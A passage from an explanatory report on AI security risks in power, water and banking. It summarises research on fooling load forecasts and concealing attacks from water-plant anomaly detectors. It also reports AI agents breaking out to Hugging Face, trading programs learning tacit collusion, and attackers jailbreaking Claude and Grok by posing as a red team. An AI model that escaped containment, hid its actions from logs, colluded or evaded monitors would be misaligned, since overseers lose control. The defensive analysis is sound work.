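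PyPI also recommends lock files, which record the exact version and a checksum of every package so that the installer rejects anything different. They protect an operator until it next updates. For updates, PyPI suggests a cooldown, in which the installer ignores anything published within a set period, such as the last three days. Three days would have been more than long enough to block the LiteLLM packages. A cooldown also delays urgent repairs unless the operator exempts them.

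A component inventory lists the models and packages inside a system, including those that other packages brought in. Once somebody else has found a problem, an operator can use the inventory to check whether it is affected. On 24 March, an operator with a good inventory could have found out within minutes whether it had LiteLLM, instead of having to search every machine. An inventory can't reveal an unknown flaw, and it rarely lists the documents a model was trained on.

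Fallback suppliers help mainly with outages. Many financial firms already use several suppliers. In the Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 76% of industry respondents used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's. But an operator can't switch to a second supplier until it has retested its instructions and limits on that supplier's model, and Lewis Silkin reports that only a minority of firms had tested their exit plans. The second model may also run on the same cloud as the first, and a forged instruction that works on one model may work on both.

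Contracts can require a supplier to report incidents, allow audits, describe its training data and give notice of updates, but they can't make it report a flaw it hasn't found. Compensation arrives long after the harm, and a small customer may have to accept the supplier's standard terms. Notice of updates is probably the most useful of these terms for security, provided the operator tests the new version before relying on it. In the 2026 survey, firms reported approval and review before deployment much more often than monitoring and periodic review afterwards. A firm that tests a rented model only once may have approved a version that its supplier has since replaced.

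## Critical infrastructure: AI in power, water and transport systems

A water company that rents a model for its office work depends on its suppliers as a bank does. But it also runs operational technology (OT), where a wrong output can make a tank overflow or a pipe burst.

### How operational technology works

Most operational technology (OT) works in a loop. A sensor measures something, such as the water level in a tank. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, rugged computer, compares the reading with its instructions and sends a command to a pump or valve. Staff in a control room watch many of these loops through a supervisory system, usually called SCADA. Power stations and traffic signals work in much the same way.

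Security for operational technology (OT) puts safety and continuous service first, whereas office security often starts with keeping information secret. Copying a day's tank levels does far less harm than stopping the pumps, which cuts off a town's water, or disrupting the chemical dosing, which may make people ill. For the same reason, a company can't respond to every suspicious event by switching off the equipment, as it might with an office server. Secrecy still matters because network diagrams and control logic help an attacker plan.

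OT equipment also stays in service for decades. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, note that old devices don't support authentication or encryption. Researchers therefore usually assume that an attacker inside a plant's network can read its traffic and send false sensor readings.

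### Where AI sits in a plant

Nine agencies from seven countries wrote CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which came out in December of that year. The agencies use the Purdue model, a common way of dividing an industrial site into levels, to show where AI may run:

| Level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
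| 0: Field devices | Sensors, valves and pumps | They supply data for training models |
| 1: Local controllers | PLCs | Small trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state |
| 2: Local supervision | SCADA and operators' screens | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert staff |
| 3: Site-wide supervision | Stores of past readings, production systems | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
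| 4 and 5: Business networks | Office systems | LLMs and agents that help with business processes, and analysis of plant data |

The table includes potential uses as well as established ones. Predictive models typically run at levels 0 to 3. LLMs typically run at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant. This separation limits the damage from prompt injection, because a prompt injected through an email to an assistant on the business network can't open a valve unless the assistant has some route to the controllers. The agencies therefore prefer designs that push data from the plant to the AI system without giving it persistent access to the plant.

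A maintenance forecast leaves a person to decide whether to replace a part, whereas a model that balances loads inside a programmable logic controller acts on its own. The agencies warn that problems with a model that acts on its own can escalate before anyone notices, and they want operators to limit active control without a human in the loop. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

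In practice, it can be hard to tell advice from action. A forecast of electricity demand is only advice by itself, but it determines which power stations run if scheduling software uses it and staff approve the schedule without checking the forecast.

### What utilities have deployed

Most of the named examples are advisory. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, presents machine learning in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) as decision support that can give control-room staff recommendations at critical moments. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 American states and Washington, D.C., experimented with several uses and concluded that the technology's potential "will not be fully realized overnight" (PJM, 2024). Manufacturers are also putting models inside operational technology (OT) devices, for example to predict changes in grid frequency, and CISA notes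 that some of these devices may need an internet connection to work.

Reliable adoption figures are hard to find. For *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (2024), Crichton, Ji and colleagues reviewed government reports and other literature before a workshop with infrastructure companies and officials. They found no explicit example of generative AI in operational technology (OT) and fairly limited use of older kinds of AI. They could not tell how many energy and water organisations used AI, or whether many of the reported uses were running, planned or only possible. Their sources contained no current example from water companies' OT, though the environmental regulator's documents were old. The workshop had no representatives from transport.

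Jeremy Renshaw of the Electric Power Research Institute told Utility Dive that utility executives who had doubted AI five years earlier were now using it in "innovative projects". That suggests a change of attitude, but it doesn't show how many of the projects affect physical equipment.

### From a false temperature to a power shortage

A grid operator has to match generation to demand at every moment. Large power stations can take hours to start, so the operator decides a day ahead which ones to run, using a prediction of electricity demand called a load forecast. The forecast depends partly on temperature data, which often comes from an outside weather service.

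In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Chen, Tan and Zhang tested what would happen if an attacker altered the temperatures used to forecast electricity demand. They trained three kinds of neural network on hourly Swiss demand from January 2015 to May 2017, along with weather forecasts for Swiss cities. The attacker could change only the temperatures, by at most 4°F (2.2°C), and did not know the model's parameters.

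The researchers tried two common black-box methods. The attacker worked out the false temperatures either by using a substitute model trained on historical data or by querying the real model.

| Forecasting model | Average error without an attack | Error with a substitute model | Error with queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent network, which reads the data in time order | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
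| LSTM, a recurrent network built to retain longer patterns | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

The LSTM was the most accurate model without an attack, but its error still grew about sixfold or more.

Chen and Tan's team then used false forecasts to schedule a simplified grid with seven generators. When the attacker raised the forecast, the operator started generators it didn't need. With larger temperature changes, the extra cost on some days was about $288,000 to $360,000. That is four to five times the normal hourly cost of about $72,000, or roughly a fifth of a normal day's costs.

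Lowering the forecast is more dangerous. Suppose demand will really peak at 9,000 megawatts (MW). The simulation required a reserve of 3% above the forecast, so with a correct forecast the operator would schedule at least 9,270 MW. If the attack lowers the forecast to 8,000 MW, the operator may schedule only 8,240 MW. It would then be 760 MW short at the next day's peak, because the 240 MW reserve is meant for small errors and can't cover an error of 1,000 MW.

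When generation falls short, a grid operator has to cut off some customers, which engineers call load shedding. Over 70 simulated days with temperature changes of up to 4°F, load shedding occurred on 19 days under an attack that used a substitute model and on 22 days under one that used queries.

A real operator would probably do better than the simulated one, which could run only the generators it had scheduled the day before. Real operators update their forecasts during the day, start fast hydroelectric or gas plants, and import power. The substitute model was also trained on the same data as the real one, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that using other data could weaken the attack. But they also left out transmission line limits, and they expect the effects to be more severe on a more constrained grid.

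The attacker also has to get false temperatures into the operator's weather data, though a 4°F change is small enough to look like an ordinary forecasting error. Comparing two independent weather services forces the attacker to alter both, and it costs little compared with a day of unnecessary generation.

A false forecast could do more harm after a blackout, when the grid has less spare capacity. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) describes how such a forecast can lead operators to reconnect more demand than the damaged network can supply, causing the restoration to fail. An attacker could also cause false forecasts by planting a backdoor in the forecasting model during training. *Mind the Intention* (2026) studies these backdoors in the models that local power networks use.

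However, a bad forecast doesn't always cause a large loss. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, studied factories that shift production to hours when electricity is cheap. They trained a price-forecasting model on German data from 2023 and 2024 and gave the attacker full access to it. One attack tried to reverse the day's price pattern, making the most expensive hours look cheapest, so that the factory would buy at the worst time. If the average price was €80 and the evening peak €120, the attacker aimed for a forecast of −€40 at the peak.

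When changes to the price forecast were hard for a person to notice, factories kept about 90% of the savings from shifting production. Kortmann and Cramer found that the direction of the changes mattered as well as their size. For example, if every price in the forecast is €20 too high, the cheapest hours are still the cheapest, and the factory loses nothing. To measure its exposure, a grid operator should therefore run false forecasts through its scheduling software and check what the resulting schedule costs, since the forecast error alone can be misleading.

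### Hiding an attack at a water plant

Some plants use an anomaly detector to find intruders. The detector learns how the plant normally behaves, predicts the next readings, and raises an alarm when the actual readings differ too much. An attacker tampering with a pump wants to avoid setting off that alarm.

In *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested adversarial attacks on an anomaly detector using data from SWaT, a small water-treatment plant in Singapore that researchers use as a testbed. The plant has six stages and produces five gallons of drinking water a minute. They trained the detector on seven days of normal operation and tested it on four days that included 36 attacks. They assumed the attacker was an insider who knew everything about the detector and could alter data travelling from the sensors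 to the controllers.

The strongest attack changed sensor readings by 10% and also altered the reported states of pumps and valves. It cut the detector's accuracy from 89.40% to 28.84%, mostly by causing false alarms. The detector still flagged 84% of attack records, compared with 86% before, but only 12% of the records it flagged were real attacks. The mildest attack, a 1% change to the sensor readings alone, would have hidden an intruder better, because the detector then flagged only 53% of attack records. But so many false alarms could also help an intruder if staff stop believing them.

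SWaT has a second defence, a set of 23 fixed rules. One requires an inlet valve to be open within 12 seconds if the tank level is at or below 500 millimetres. The rules caught 88.12% of the attacks. Jia and colleagues then used a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps and recombines its best attempts, to find pump and valve states that pass the rules. The revised attacks evaded the rules and kept the detector's accuracy down to 39.56%.

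That search requires checking whether the rules would accept each attempt. Erba and colleagues point out that an attacker can't safely query a plant's detector this way, because the queries might raise the alarm. They studied WADI, a related water distribution testbed. An attacker who knew the detector and altered 4 of 82 sensors reduced the share of attack time that the detector flagged from 68% to 12%. An attacker who didn't know the detector and could alter only the sensors attached to a single controller reduced it to 36%.

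The simplest way to hide an attack is to replay old, normal sensor readings. This worked well when the attacker controlled every sensor. When the attacker controlled fewer than about 95% of them, the replayed readings often clashed with the genuine ones, and in one of the two datasets they raised more alarms than the same attack with no concealment.

Erba and colleagues calculated the 12% detection rate from individual moments rather than whole attacks. The detector could miss most of a long attack and still raise an alarm at some point, so the chance of an attack going completely unnoticed may be lower than 88%.

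Poisoning a detector seems harder than evading it. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) reports attempts to poison detectors that keep learning, so that they would accept ten of the SWaT attacks as normal. The detectors were highly resistant, and even a long search could not make them accept a large anomaly without also raising false alarms on normal data. However, Jia and colleagues cite another study in which poisoning did hide certain attacks.

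A testbed can show that a method works on real pumps and sensors, but not how often anyone would use it or whether an intruder would get into a working company's network unnoticed. It also leaves out the people who might notice an attack, such as night-shift staff who know how the pumps should sound and customers who report low pressure. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their testbeds are smaller than industrial plants, and they did not test whether fooling the detector would let an attacker break the system. An attacker who can rewrite sensor data can already do damage, so fooling the detector mainly gives them more time to do it.

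Defenders can train a second model to detect the altered data, but it may detect only the kinds of changes it was trained on. At SWaT, one such model trained on 1% changes to the sensor readings detected all four kinds of attack about 99% of the time. The same type of model trained on 10% changes did no better than guessing on the 1% changes. Authenticating sensor signals would stop an attacker from faking readings in transit, but a company with old equipment would have to replace or modify much of it.

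### The agencies' four principles

CISA and its partners group their advice under four principles:

- Understand AI, including its particular risks, and train staff to question its output.
- Consider whether AI suits the task, or whether an established technology would do.
- Set up governance, with clear responsibilities and thorough testing before use.
- Build in human oversight and ways for the system to fail safely.

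In its announcement, the NSA (2025) encouraged operators to add AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks. That standard is hard to meet when a conventional alarm or a fixed maintenance schedule already provides most of the benefit AI would offer.

The first risk the agencies list is manipulation, which could also bypass a plant's safety measures. They also list drift, which can happen without an attacker. If a plant replaces an old pump with a stronger one, a model trained on data from the old pump may become less accurate, and staff may not realize that the new pump is the cause.

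False alarms can cause unnecessary shutdowns and distract staff. The WADI detector had a false-positive rate of 1%. Because the plant records data every second, that rate amounts to 864 wrongly flagged seconds a day, or more than 14 minutes. If a real attack happens once in ten years, nearly every alarm will be false. The agencies therefore ask operators to compare the number of false alarms with how often the real event occurs.

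Staff who rely on a model may also lose the skill to run the plant without it. The agencies suggest training staff to check the model's output by other means, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses.

The agencies give the example of a hypothetical company that wants a model to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and cut downtime by 25%. The risk they cite is replacing equipment too early. A missed failure would presumably cost more, so the company would be wise to keep its ordinary inspections.

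The agencies also advise operators to have suppliers disclose any AI in their products and to keep the ability to turn it off. All of this advice is voluntary, and the agencies say that current international standards for AI are mainly for office systems. Existing rules still apply when a company adds an AI model to a system they cover. In the United States, these include NERC's mandatory reliability and security standards for the electricity grid. The American government was still collecting views on AI in 2024. NERC's *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* responded to a Department of Energy request about how AI could improve the grid's reliability and security.

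### When safety systems and manual operation help

In one recorded type of attack on SWaT, the attacker makes the reported water level rise by 1 millimetre a second. After five minutes the reading is 300 millimetres too high. The controller keeps pumping water out of a tank that is already low, which can damage the pump. A float switch wired directly to the pump's power supply would prevent this because it measures the water level independently.

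Other infrastructure has similar protection. In railway signalling, a system called an interlocking blocks conflicting routes, so a bad timetable from a model may delay trains but shouldn't put two on the same stretch of track. When the frequency on a power grid falls too far, automatic relays disconnect some customers to prevent a much larger blackout.

These systems help only when they are independent. If the float switch reports through the same network as the level sensor, an attacker who controls that network can fake both. They also act only at dangerous limits, so they won't stop an attack that slowly wears out a pump or makes a grid operator run an extra generator every day. And if a safety device keeps shutting down the plant unnecessarily, somebody may disconnect it.

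A company that has cut its night shift because software runs the plant may have nobody to operate it manually when the software fails. The agencies recommend planning how to bypass or replace an AI system and setting thresholds at which the plant returns to ordinary automation. A company could test the plan by switching off the model for a day. If it can't do that safely, it probably relies on the model more than its procedures reflect.

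### Has an attack on AI caused an outage?

None of these studies documents a confirmed attack on an AI component that caused a physical outage. The studies tested attacks on forecasts and detectors in simulations and testbeds and did not search incident records, so they don't rule out that such an attack has happened. CISA's November 2026 alert on automated attack software mentioned critical infrastructure organisations but concerned ordinary networks.

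Attackers have hidden physical damage behind false readings. Stuxnet, malware that sabotaged nuclear centrifuges, changed their speed while reporting false sensor values, as Erba and colleagues recount. It did not have to fool a machine-learning model to do this.

Poulsen (2009), in *Ex-Employee Fingered in Texas Power Company Hack*, reported that an intruder had crippled the energy forecast system of Energy Future Holdings, a large Texas power company, for a day that March. The intrusion cost the company more than $26,000, and the FBI searched a former employee's home. According to Datamation's *Breached VPN Reveals Corporate Insecurity*, the company said its operations had never been at risk.

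This was an ordinary break-in, whether or not the forecasts came from machine learning. The case is some evidence that a power company can manage for a day without a forecast. But its staff knew the system was down. With a false forecast, they might have carried on as usual, because they would have had no sign that they needed the backup.

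## Finance: AI in fraud detection, credit, trading and payments

Financial firms have used machine learning to detect fraud for decades, according to FinRegLab's *From Innovation to Impact* (2026). An attacker who fools a bank's fraud model may get money immediately, while one who fools a power company's demand forecast still has to find a way to profit from it. Financial firms therefore faced attackers with a strong motive well before most other operators had models worth attacking.

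### Which decisions depend on models

A fraudster learns more from some of a bank's models than from others, because he doesn't see all their results equally soon:

| Decision | What the model does | When an attacker learns the result |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Scores a payment, which the bank's software then passes, delays or blocks | Within seconds |
| Money laundering | Flags customers and transfers for investigators | Late or never, because banks generally may not tell customers that they have reported them |
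| Credit | Estimates whether an applicant will repay | Within minutes or days |
| Trading | Forecasts prices or places orders | Almost at once, if the orders move the market price |
| Customer service | Answers questions and sometimes acts on requests | During the conversation |

Several companies described their systems at a FinRegLab event in November 2025. Stripe, which processes payments for businesses, has built a large model to find patterns of fraud. The lender Affirm uses generative AI to develop credit measures and to write notices telling applicants why it refused them credit. Sardine sells agents that check new customers' identities and review transactions. Capital One and JPMorganChase have released AI tools that help customers buy cars and arrange travel, tasks in which a wrong answer doesn't put their deposits at risk. These examples are the companies' own descriptions, and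 both banks sponsored the FinRegLab report.

### How many financial firms use AI

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, surveyed 628 organisations in 151 jurisdictions, of which 352 were financial firms and the rest AI vendors and regulators. Among the financial firms, 81% were adopting AI "at some level". AI agents were in use at 52% of these firms, but only 23% had moved beyond piloting them. Including pilots, 74% used AI for customer support, 57% for fraud detection and 54% for modelling credit risk.

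These averages probably overstate AI adoption at ordinary banks. Financial technology companies made up 58% of the financial firms in the sample, and 57% of them were adopting agents, compared with 45% of traditional institutions.

In Britain, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) have surveyed firms about AI every two years. Lewis Silkin reports that the share using it rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026. However, the 2024 figure comes from 118 firms and the 2026 figure from 196, and the mix of firms changed. In the Bank of England's 2024 results, 95% of insurers used AI, compared with 57% of a group that included payment firms and exchanges, so a sample with more insurers would show a rise even if no firm had started using AI.

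The 2026 survey found agents at 80% of firms, but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. With 105 full responses, 2% is about two firms. Legal 500 reports that most of the agents helped people who then made and carried out the decisions. Even counting planned uses, fewer than 10% of firms expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments. The 2024 survey found that 2% of AI uses involved fully autonomous decision-making, but because that is a share of uses rather than firms, the two figures don't show that autonomy has stayed the same.

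The kind of model has changed more clearly. In 2024 the most common type was gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees into one score, and large general-purpose models accounted for 17% of uses. By 2026 generative AI made up 56% of the systems that firms reported. A bank that once worried mainly about evasion now also has to worry about prompt injection. Just ten respondents ran 62% of the systems that firms rated as highly important.

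Hong Kong's securities regulator found somewhat more caution, though it may have used a narrower definition. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* reports that six of 20 large institutions (30%) used agents in July and August 2026, and another five (25%) were piloting them. Some used agents in trading-related work, and 90% had connected AI tools to their internal systems.

### Why fraudsters learn faster than banks

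A card thief knows within seconds whether a payment has gone through, but the bank may not learn that it was theft until the cardholder reads her statement. If a gang makes 20 payments a day and customers take ten days to complain, the gang will have made 200 attempts before the bank has its first confirmed example to train on. Lunghi and colleagues tested a card-fraud program that learned from whether each payment went through, and it got most of its first 300 attempts past a neural network.

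Lenders reveal more about their decisions than card issuers do, because American law requires them to give rejected applicants the main reasons. This helps honest applicants correct mistakes, but it also helps fraudsters improve their forgeries. Suppose a fraudster applies under a false name and is told that his income is too low for the loan. He applies under another name with a larger forged income, and is told that his credit history is too short. Now that he knows which of perhaps 20 details mattered, he buys a stolen identity with a longer credit history, and the lender approves his third application.

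The lender can't keep the reasons secret, so it has to make the details harder to forge, for example by confirming the income with the employer. That slows down every loan and costs money. The lender can also take months to discover a fraud, because a patient fraudster makes the first few repayments. If the lender retrains its model during those months, it may record the loan as a good one and train the model on that mistake.

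### Trading models

JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and the investment firms Citadel and Bridgewater don't allow AI to make trading decisions on its own, according to 凤凰网财经's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. A person doesn't approve every trade in the market, however, because conventional programs have placed orders automatically for many years, following rules that people wrote.

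Researchers at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, simulated AI programs trading with one another. The programs responded repeatedly to each other's trades and could end up manipulating prices, although they never communicated.

An invented example shows how programs could learn this. Suppose two programs detect that a share is underpriced. If both buy heavily, the price jumps and each earns $4 a day. If both buy slowly, the price stays low for longer and each earns $6. If only one buys heavily, it earns $8 and the other earns $2. On any single day, a program earns more by buying heavily, whatever the other does. But if the other responds by buying heavily from the next day on, the first program gains an extra $2 on day one and then earns $2 a day less than if both had kept buying slowly, so by the third day it is worse off. A program that learns from trial and reward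 can therefore learn to keep buying slowly. The share then stays underpriced for longer, and people who sell at that price lose money.

*AI trong ngành tài chính*, from Vietnam's state news agency TTXVN, reports that the Wharton researchers expect such collusion to reduce liquidity, the ease of buying or selling without moving the price, and to leave shares priced further from their proper value. Those conditions could contribute to a sudden crash. The simulation shows that learning programs can collude, but not that any have done so in a real market. It involves no attacker, and the programs do not exchange the messages that investigators of market manipulation usually look for.

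Someone could also attack a trading program by changing its input. A trader who wants to buy 10,000 shares at $50 might place large sell orders that he intends to cancel. If programs treat those orders as a sign of falling prices and sell, the price may drop to $49.90, saving him $1,000. This is called spoofing, and it is illegal in the United States and Britain. In the evasion formula, his false orders are the change to the input. Financial risk limits that change, because somebody may accept the orders before he cancels them, and he would then have to sell shares he never meant to sell.

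### Customers' agents inside their accounts

Some customers give an AI assistant access to their bank accounts to analyse their spending. Mother Jones, citing Axios, reports that leading American banks have found unapproved agents operating in customers' accounts, sometimes independently of the customers' instructions. Meta's assistant Muse, for example, connects through Plaid, a service that shares financial data. Many users give Plaid their bank passwords, although most banks' guidelines require people to log in themselves.

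A bank learns little from a correct password about who is using it. A customer's AI agent may move through an account faster than a person and connect from a data centre instead of the customer's phone, but a thief's software may do the same. Blocking everything that behaves this way would lock out customers, while training the fraud model to accept it would make theft easier. A senior bank official told Axios that banks had trouble telling agents apart and distinguishing authorised agents from those that had gone rogue.

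JPMorgan, Citigroup and Bank of America have restricted automated access, and many banks give certain tools read-only access. This prevents an agent from moving money even if it has picked up an injected instruction from an email. The agent can still leak a customer's balance and recent payments, which would help a fraudster who calls the customer claiming to be from the bank.

JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said, "We're not going to allow just any outside agent to come in," and called such access too risky for clients and the bank. Banks may also have a commercial reason to keep agents out, since an assistant that compares savings rates could send their customers to a competitor, but the security problem would exist regardless.

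A bank could instead give each agent its own credential, which the customer could cancel. The credential might allow payments of up to $200 a month to people she has paid before. The bank would then know when it was dealing with an agent, and a mistake could cost her at most $200 a month. This takes more work than blocking agents, and their developers would have to cooperate.

In its November 2026 guidance, the FCA asks firms to prepare for such customers. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, a firm should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. It should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, and what liabilities it would take on. Suppose a customer asks for a flight under $300 and her agent buys one for $900. The bank's records show a correct login and a valid payment,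 so she and the bank may each reasonably claim that the other should bear the loss.

### Banks' own agents after the breakouts

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, several large and mid-sized American banks set up teams to check whether their own agents could escape in a similar way. In November 2026 Hindustan Times reported the changes the banks had made, citing unnamed people in banking and the wider industry. The breakouts had not affected any bank.

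The best supported changes, described by four sources, were tighter limits on what agents can reach and better ways to stop them. Banks were separating agents from critical systems and reviewing "kill switches", which disconnect an agent that malfunctions or is hijacked. A kill switch also has to find any other processes the agent has started, since these may keep running after the agent stops. Banks were also studying how to detect an agent that starts using an employee's credentials.

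Evidence for other changes comes from one or two sources. Two said that banks were keeping test environments separate from live systems. One said that banks were limiting how long an agent can work and keeping passwords and activity records out of its reach. Protecting the records prevents an agent from hiding what it has done, even by accident. Some of these controls already existed, and banks had tested or extended them.

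Shutting down an agent can also do harm. If a bank turns off an agent that reviews suspicious payments, somebody has to hold those payments, release them or check them by hand. According to one source, banks were testing backups for fraud detection, loan processing and reviews of financial crime.

Limiting the number of actions an AI agent can take may protect a bank better than a manual off switch. Sultan Meghji, a technology consultant and former official at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), pointed out that an agent could take a bad action "and then take a thousand more in 20 seconds". At that rate, it would take 30,000 more in the ten minutes a manager might spend deciding whether to stop it. A limit of 500 actions would stop it automatically after ten seconds. The limit would also interrupt some legitimate work, so the bank would have to set a separate one for each task.

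In American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, Meghji compared the danger to a failure at the trading firm Knight Capital. In August 2012, Knight accidentally reactivated an old test program during a software update. The program made millions of mistaken trades, and Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes. This was conventional software and no attacker was involved, but as with the danger Meghji described, the loss grew because the program acted faster than people could stop it.

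### What the survey of bankers measured

That article's headline misstates the survey. For the first half of 2026, Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products to banks, asked 230 American banking professionals which area of AI risk their bank was least prepared for. Of these, 34% named kill-switch protocols and 38% named reporting AI failures to regulators. American Banker added the two figures and wrote that 72% of banks lack these measures.

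The true share of banks without a switch could be lower or higher than 34%, because respondents chose their bank's weakest area. A banker whose bank has a tested switch could still have chosen it if the bank's other controls were even better. A banker who chose failure reporting may work at a bank with no switch. The respondents were also individuals, so several could have come from the same bank.

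In their answers, bankers named preparations for failure more often than anything else, which suggests where they feel exposed. Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America executive, told American Banker that a bank needs to decide in advance who may shut off a model, what should trigger the shutdown, what replaces the model and who tells the regulator. He doesn't consider an off switch a control unless someone has tested it in live use.

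### The software flaws that Mythos found

Banks have also had to fix flaws in ordinary software because AI has become good at finding them. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at this. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026) reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley had access. According to a source with knowledge of the findings, the model was finding several hundred to thousands of flaws of low to moderate severity.

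Minor flaws matter because Mythos was good at combining them. Suppose one flaw reveals the usernames of a bank's staff, a second allows unlimited guesses at their passwords, and a third lets any employee who has logged in reach an old payments server. None is urgent by itself, and a bank that repairs the most severe flaws first might leave all three unrepaired for months. Together they let an outsider reach the payments server. A thousand minor flaws can form almost 500,000 pairs. Most pairs would be useless, but software can check far more of them than a person can.

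Banks were therefore repairing some flaws within days, when they might once have left them for weeks. With faster repairs, banks may need to take systems offline more often and may have less time to test each change. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) stated that rapid advances in the most capable AI had increased the risks to financial stability from cyberattacks and operational failures. TTXVN reports that the Bank listed the race to repair software as a possible cause of disruption.

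Smaller banks mostly had to rely on what larger ones told them. Reuters' sources attributed this partly to the cost of the model. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens, or pieces of text, and $125 per million output tokens. Reading 100 million tokens of code once would therefore cost $2,500, and searching it many times would cost much more. But restricted access and a shortage of people to make the repairs were probably greater obstacles for many small banks.

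Banks also needed more than the model. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike said that his team spent a weekend working out how to use Mythos before looking for flaws. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience* describes an FCA review, published in September, in which British firms attributed more of the value to the tools, data and controls around a model than to the model itself. Firms also had to decide how much confidential information to give the model, because a complete list of a bank's unrepaired flaws would be very useful to a thief.

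### The alleged campaign against Latin American banks

Straiker, a security vendor, says criminals have targeted more than 400 financial organisations in Latin America with AI agents that used Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. The agents allegedly collected passwords and customer information and got into bank accounts with little human help.

Business Today reports that the attackers got around the models' safety restrictions by posing as an authorised red team. When a model still refused, they allegedly used attack code they already had. If so, refusals slowed the attackers but did not stop them, and people or older software still did part of the work.

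The figure of 400 counts targets, and nobody has independently verified how many of them the attackers breached. Straiker did not name the organisations. It reported finding a database with thousands of records, including account details and passwords, but some of the records could have come from earlier thefts. Anthropic reportedly investigated and revoked a compromised credential the attackers had used, which supports the claim that somebody misused Claude but not the claims about the banks. Straiker has a commercial interest in publicising attacks by AI agents. Even if its account is correct, the attackers used AI against the banks' ordinary systems and did not have to fool a bank's own model.

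### What supervisors ask of banks

American supervisors treat predictive models and agents differently. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, revised its guidance on models in April 2026. American Banker reports that the revised guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a card-fraud score but not an agent that reads about a blocked payment and recommends releasing it.

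Banks still can't ignore AI agents, because examiners ask about them. Reuters' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks during examinations to map their use of AI in lending, identity checks and sanctions screening. They also asked about kill switches, client data, vendors and the vendors' subcontractors. Reuters' sources said the regulators were trying to understand the technology and were not yet prescribing how to use it. The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC also planned a formal request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, but the request would not impose any rules.

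Several firms praised SS1/23, an older statement on model risk from British supervisors, at meetings with the Bank of England in late 2025, but the Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) also records a difficulty with it. Firms traditionally check a model by understanding how it turns inputs into outputs, and several participants said this would not work for generative AI and agents. They suggested relying more on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system can do. For an agent that makes payments, a limit on the amount is easier to check than the model's reasoning.

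The FCA has since become more specific. In October 2026 it published examples of good and poor practice, which The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) summarises. Firms should stress-test their AI systems, have a fallback, and know whether they depend on a single model. Poor practice included adding controls only after a system was in use.

The FCA's November guidance on agents makes the firm and its senior managers responsible for compliance, even when a supplier provides the AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* lists the possible penalties, including fines, bans on individuals and prosecution. The article also states that banks now use agents to move money and make investment decisions. Some may, but the survey the FCA published a month earlier suggests that few firms even plan to.

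Many firms don't share the FCA's view of responsibility. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey, 38% of regulators placed primary responsibility for AI on the regulated firm, but only 18% of financial firms and 16% of vendors did. Firms and vendors more often preferred to decide case by case. A bank that expects its vendor to share responsibility may find after an incident that the contract doesn't provide for this and the regulator disagrees.

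In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. It covers their information technology generally, including AI systems. Firms must manage and test their systems, report major incidents, keep a register of their technology contracts, and plan how to leave suppliers that support critical functions. If an AI model that a bank rents fails, the bank may have to report the failure and should already have a plan for leaving the supplier.

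A bank might not have to report an evasion attack under DORA, because the law defines an incident as an event that compromises the security of a firm's systems. A thief who splits a payment to get it past a fraud model steals money while every system runs as its developers intended. The FCA has said its incident reporting will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses, which could include such an attack if the bank recognises that someone has fooled its model.

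## Healthcare: AI in imaging, clinical advice and patient records

A wrong diagnosis can cause harm that a hospital can't reverse, such as surgery on a healthy lung or months of untreated tumour growth, whereas a bank can refund a customer when its fraud model misses a theft. But fewer people stand to make money from a wrong diagnosis than from a wrong payment, and many attacks on medical models have occurred only in research.

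### Where AI enters care

| Use | What the AI does | Where its input comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Image triage | Flags scans that look urgent, so that a radiologist reads them sooner | The scanner, or another clinic that sends its images |
| Risk prediction | Estimates which patients are likely to get worse | Hospital records and monitors |
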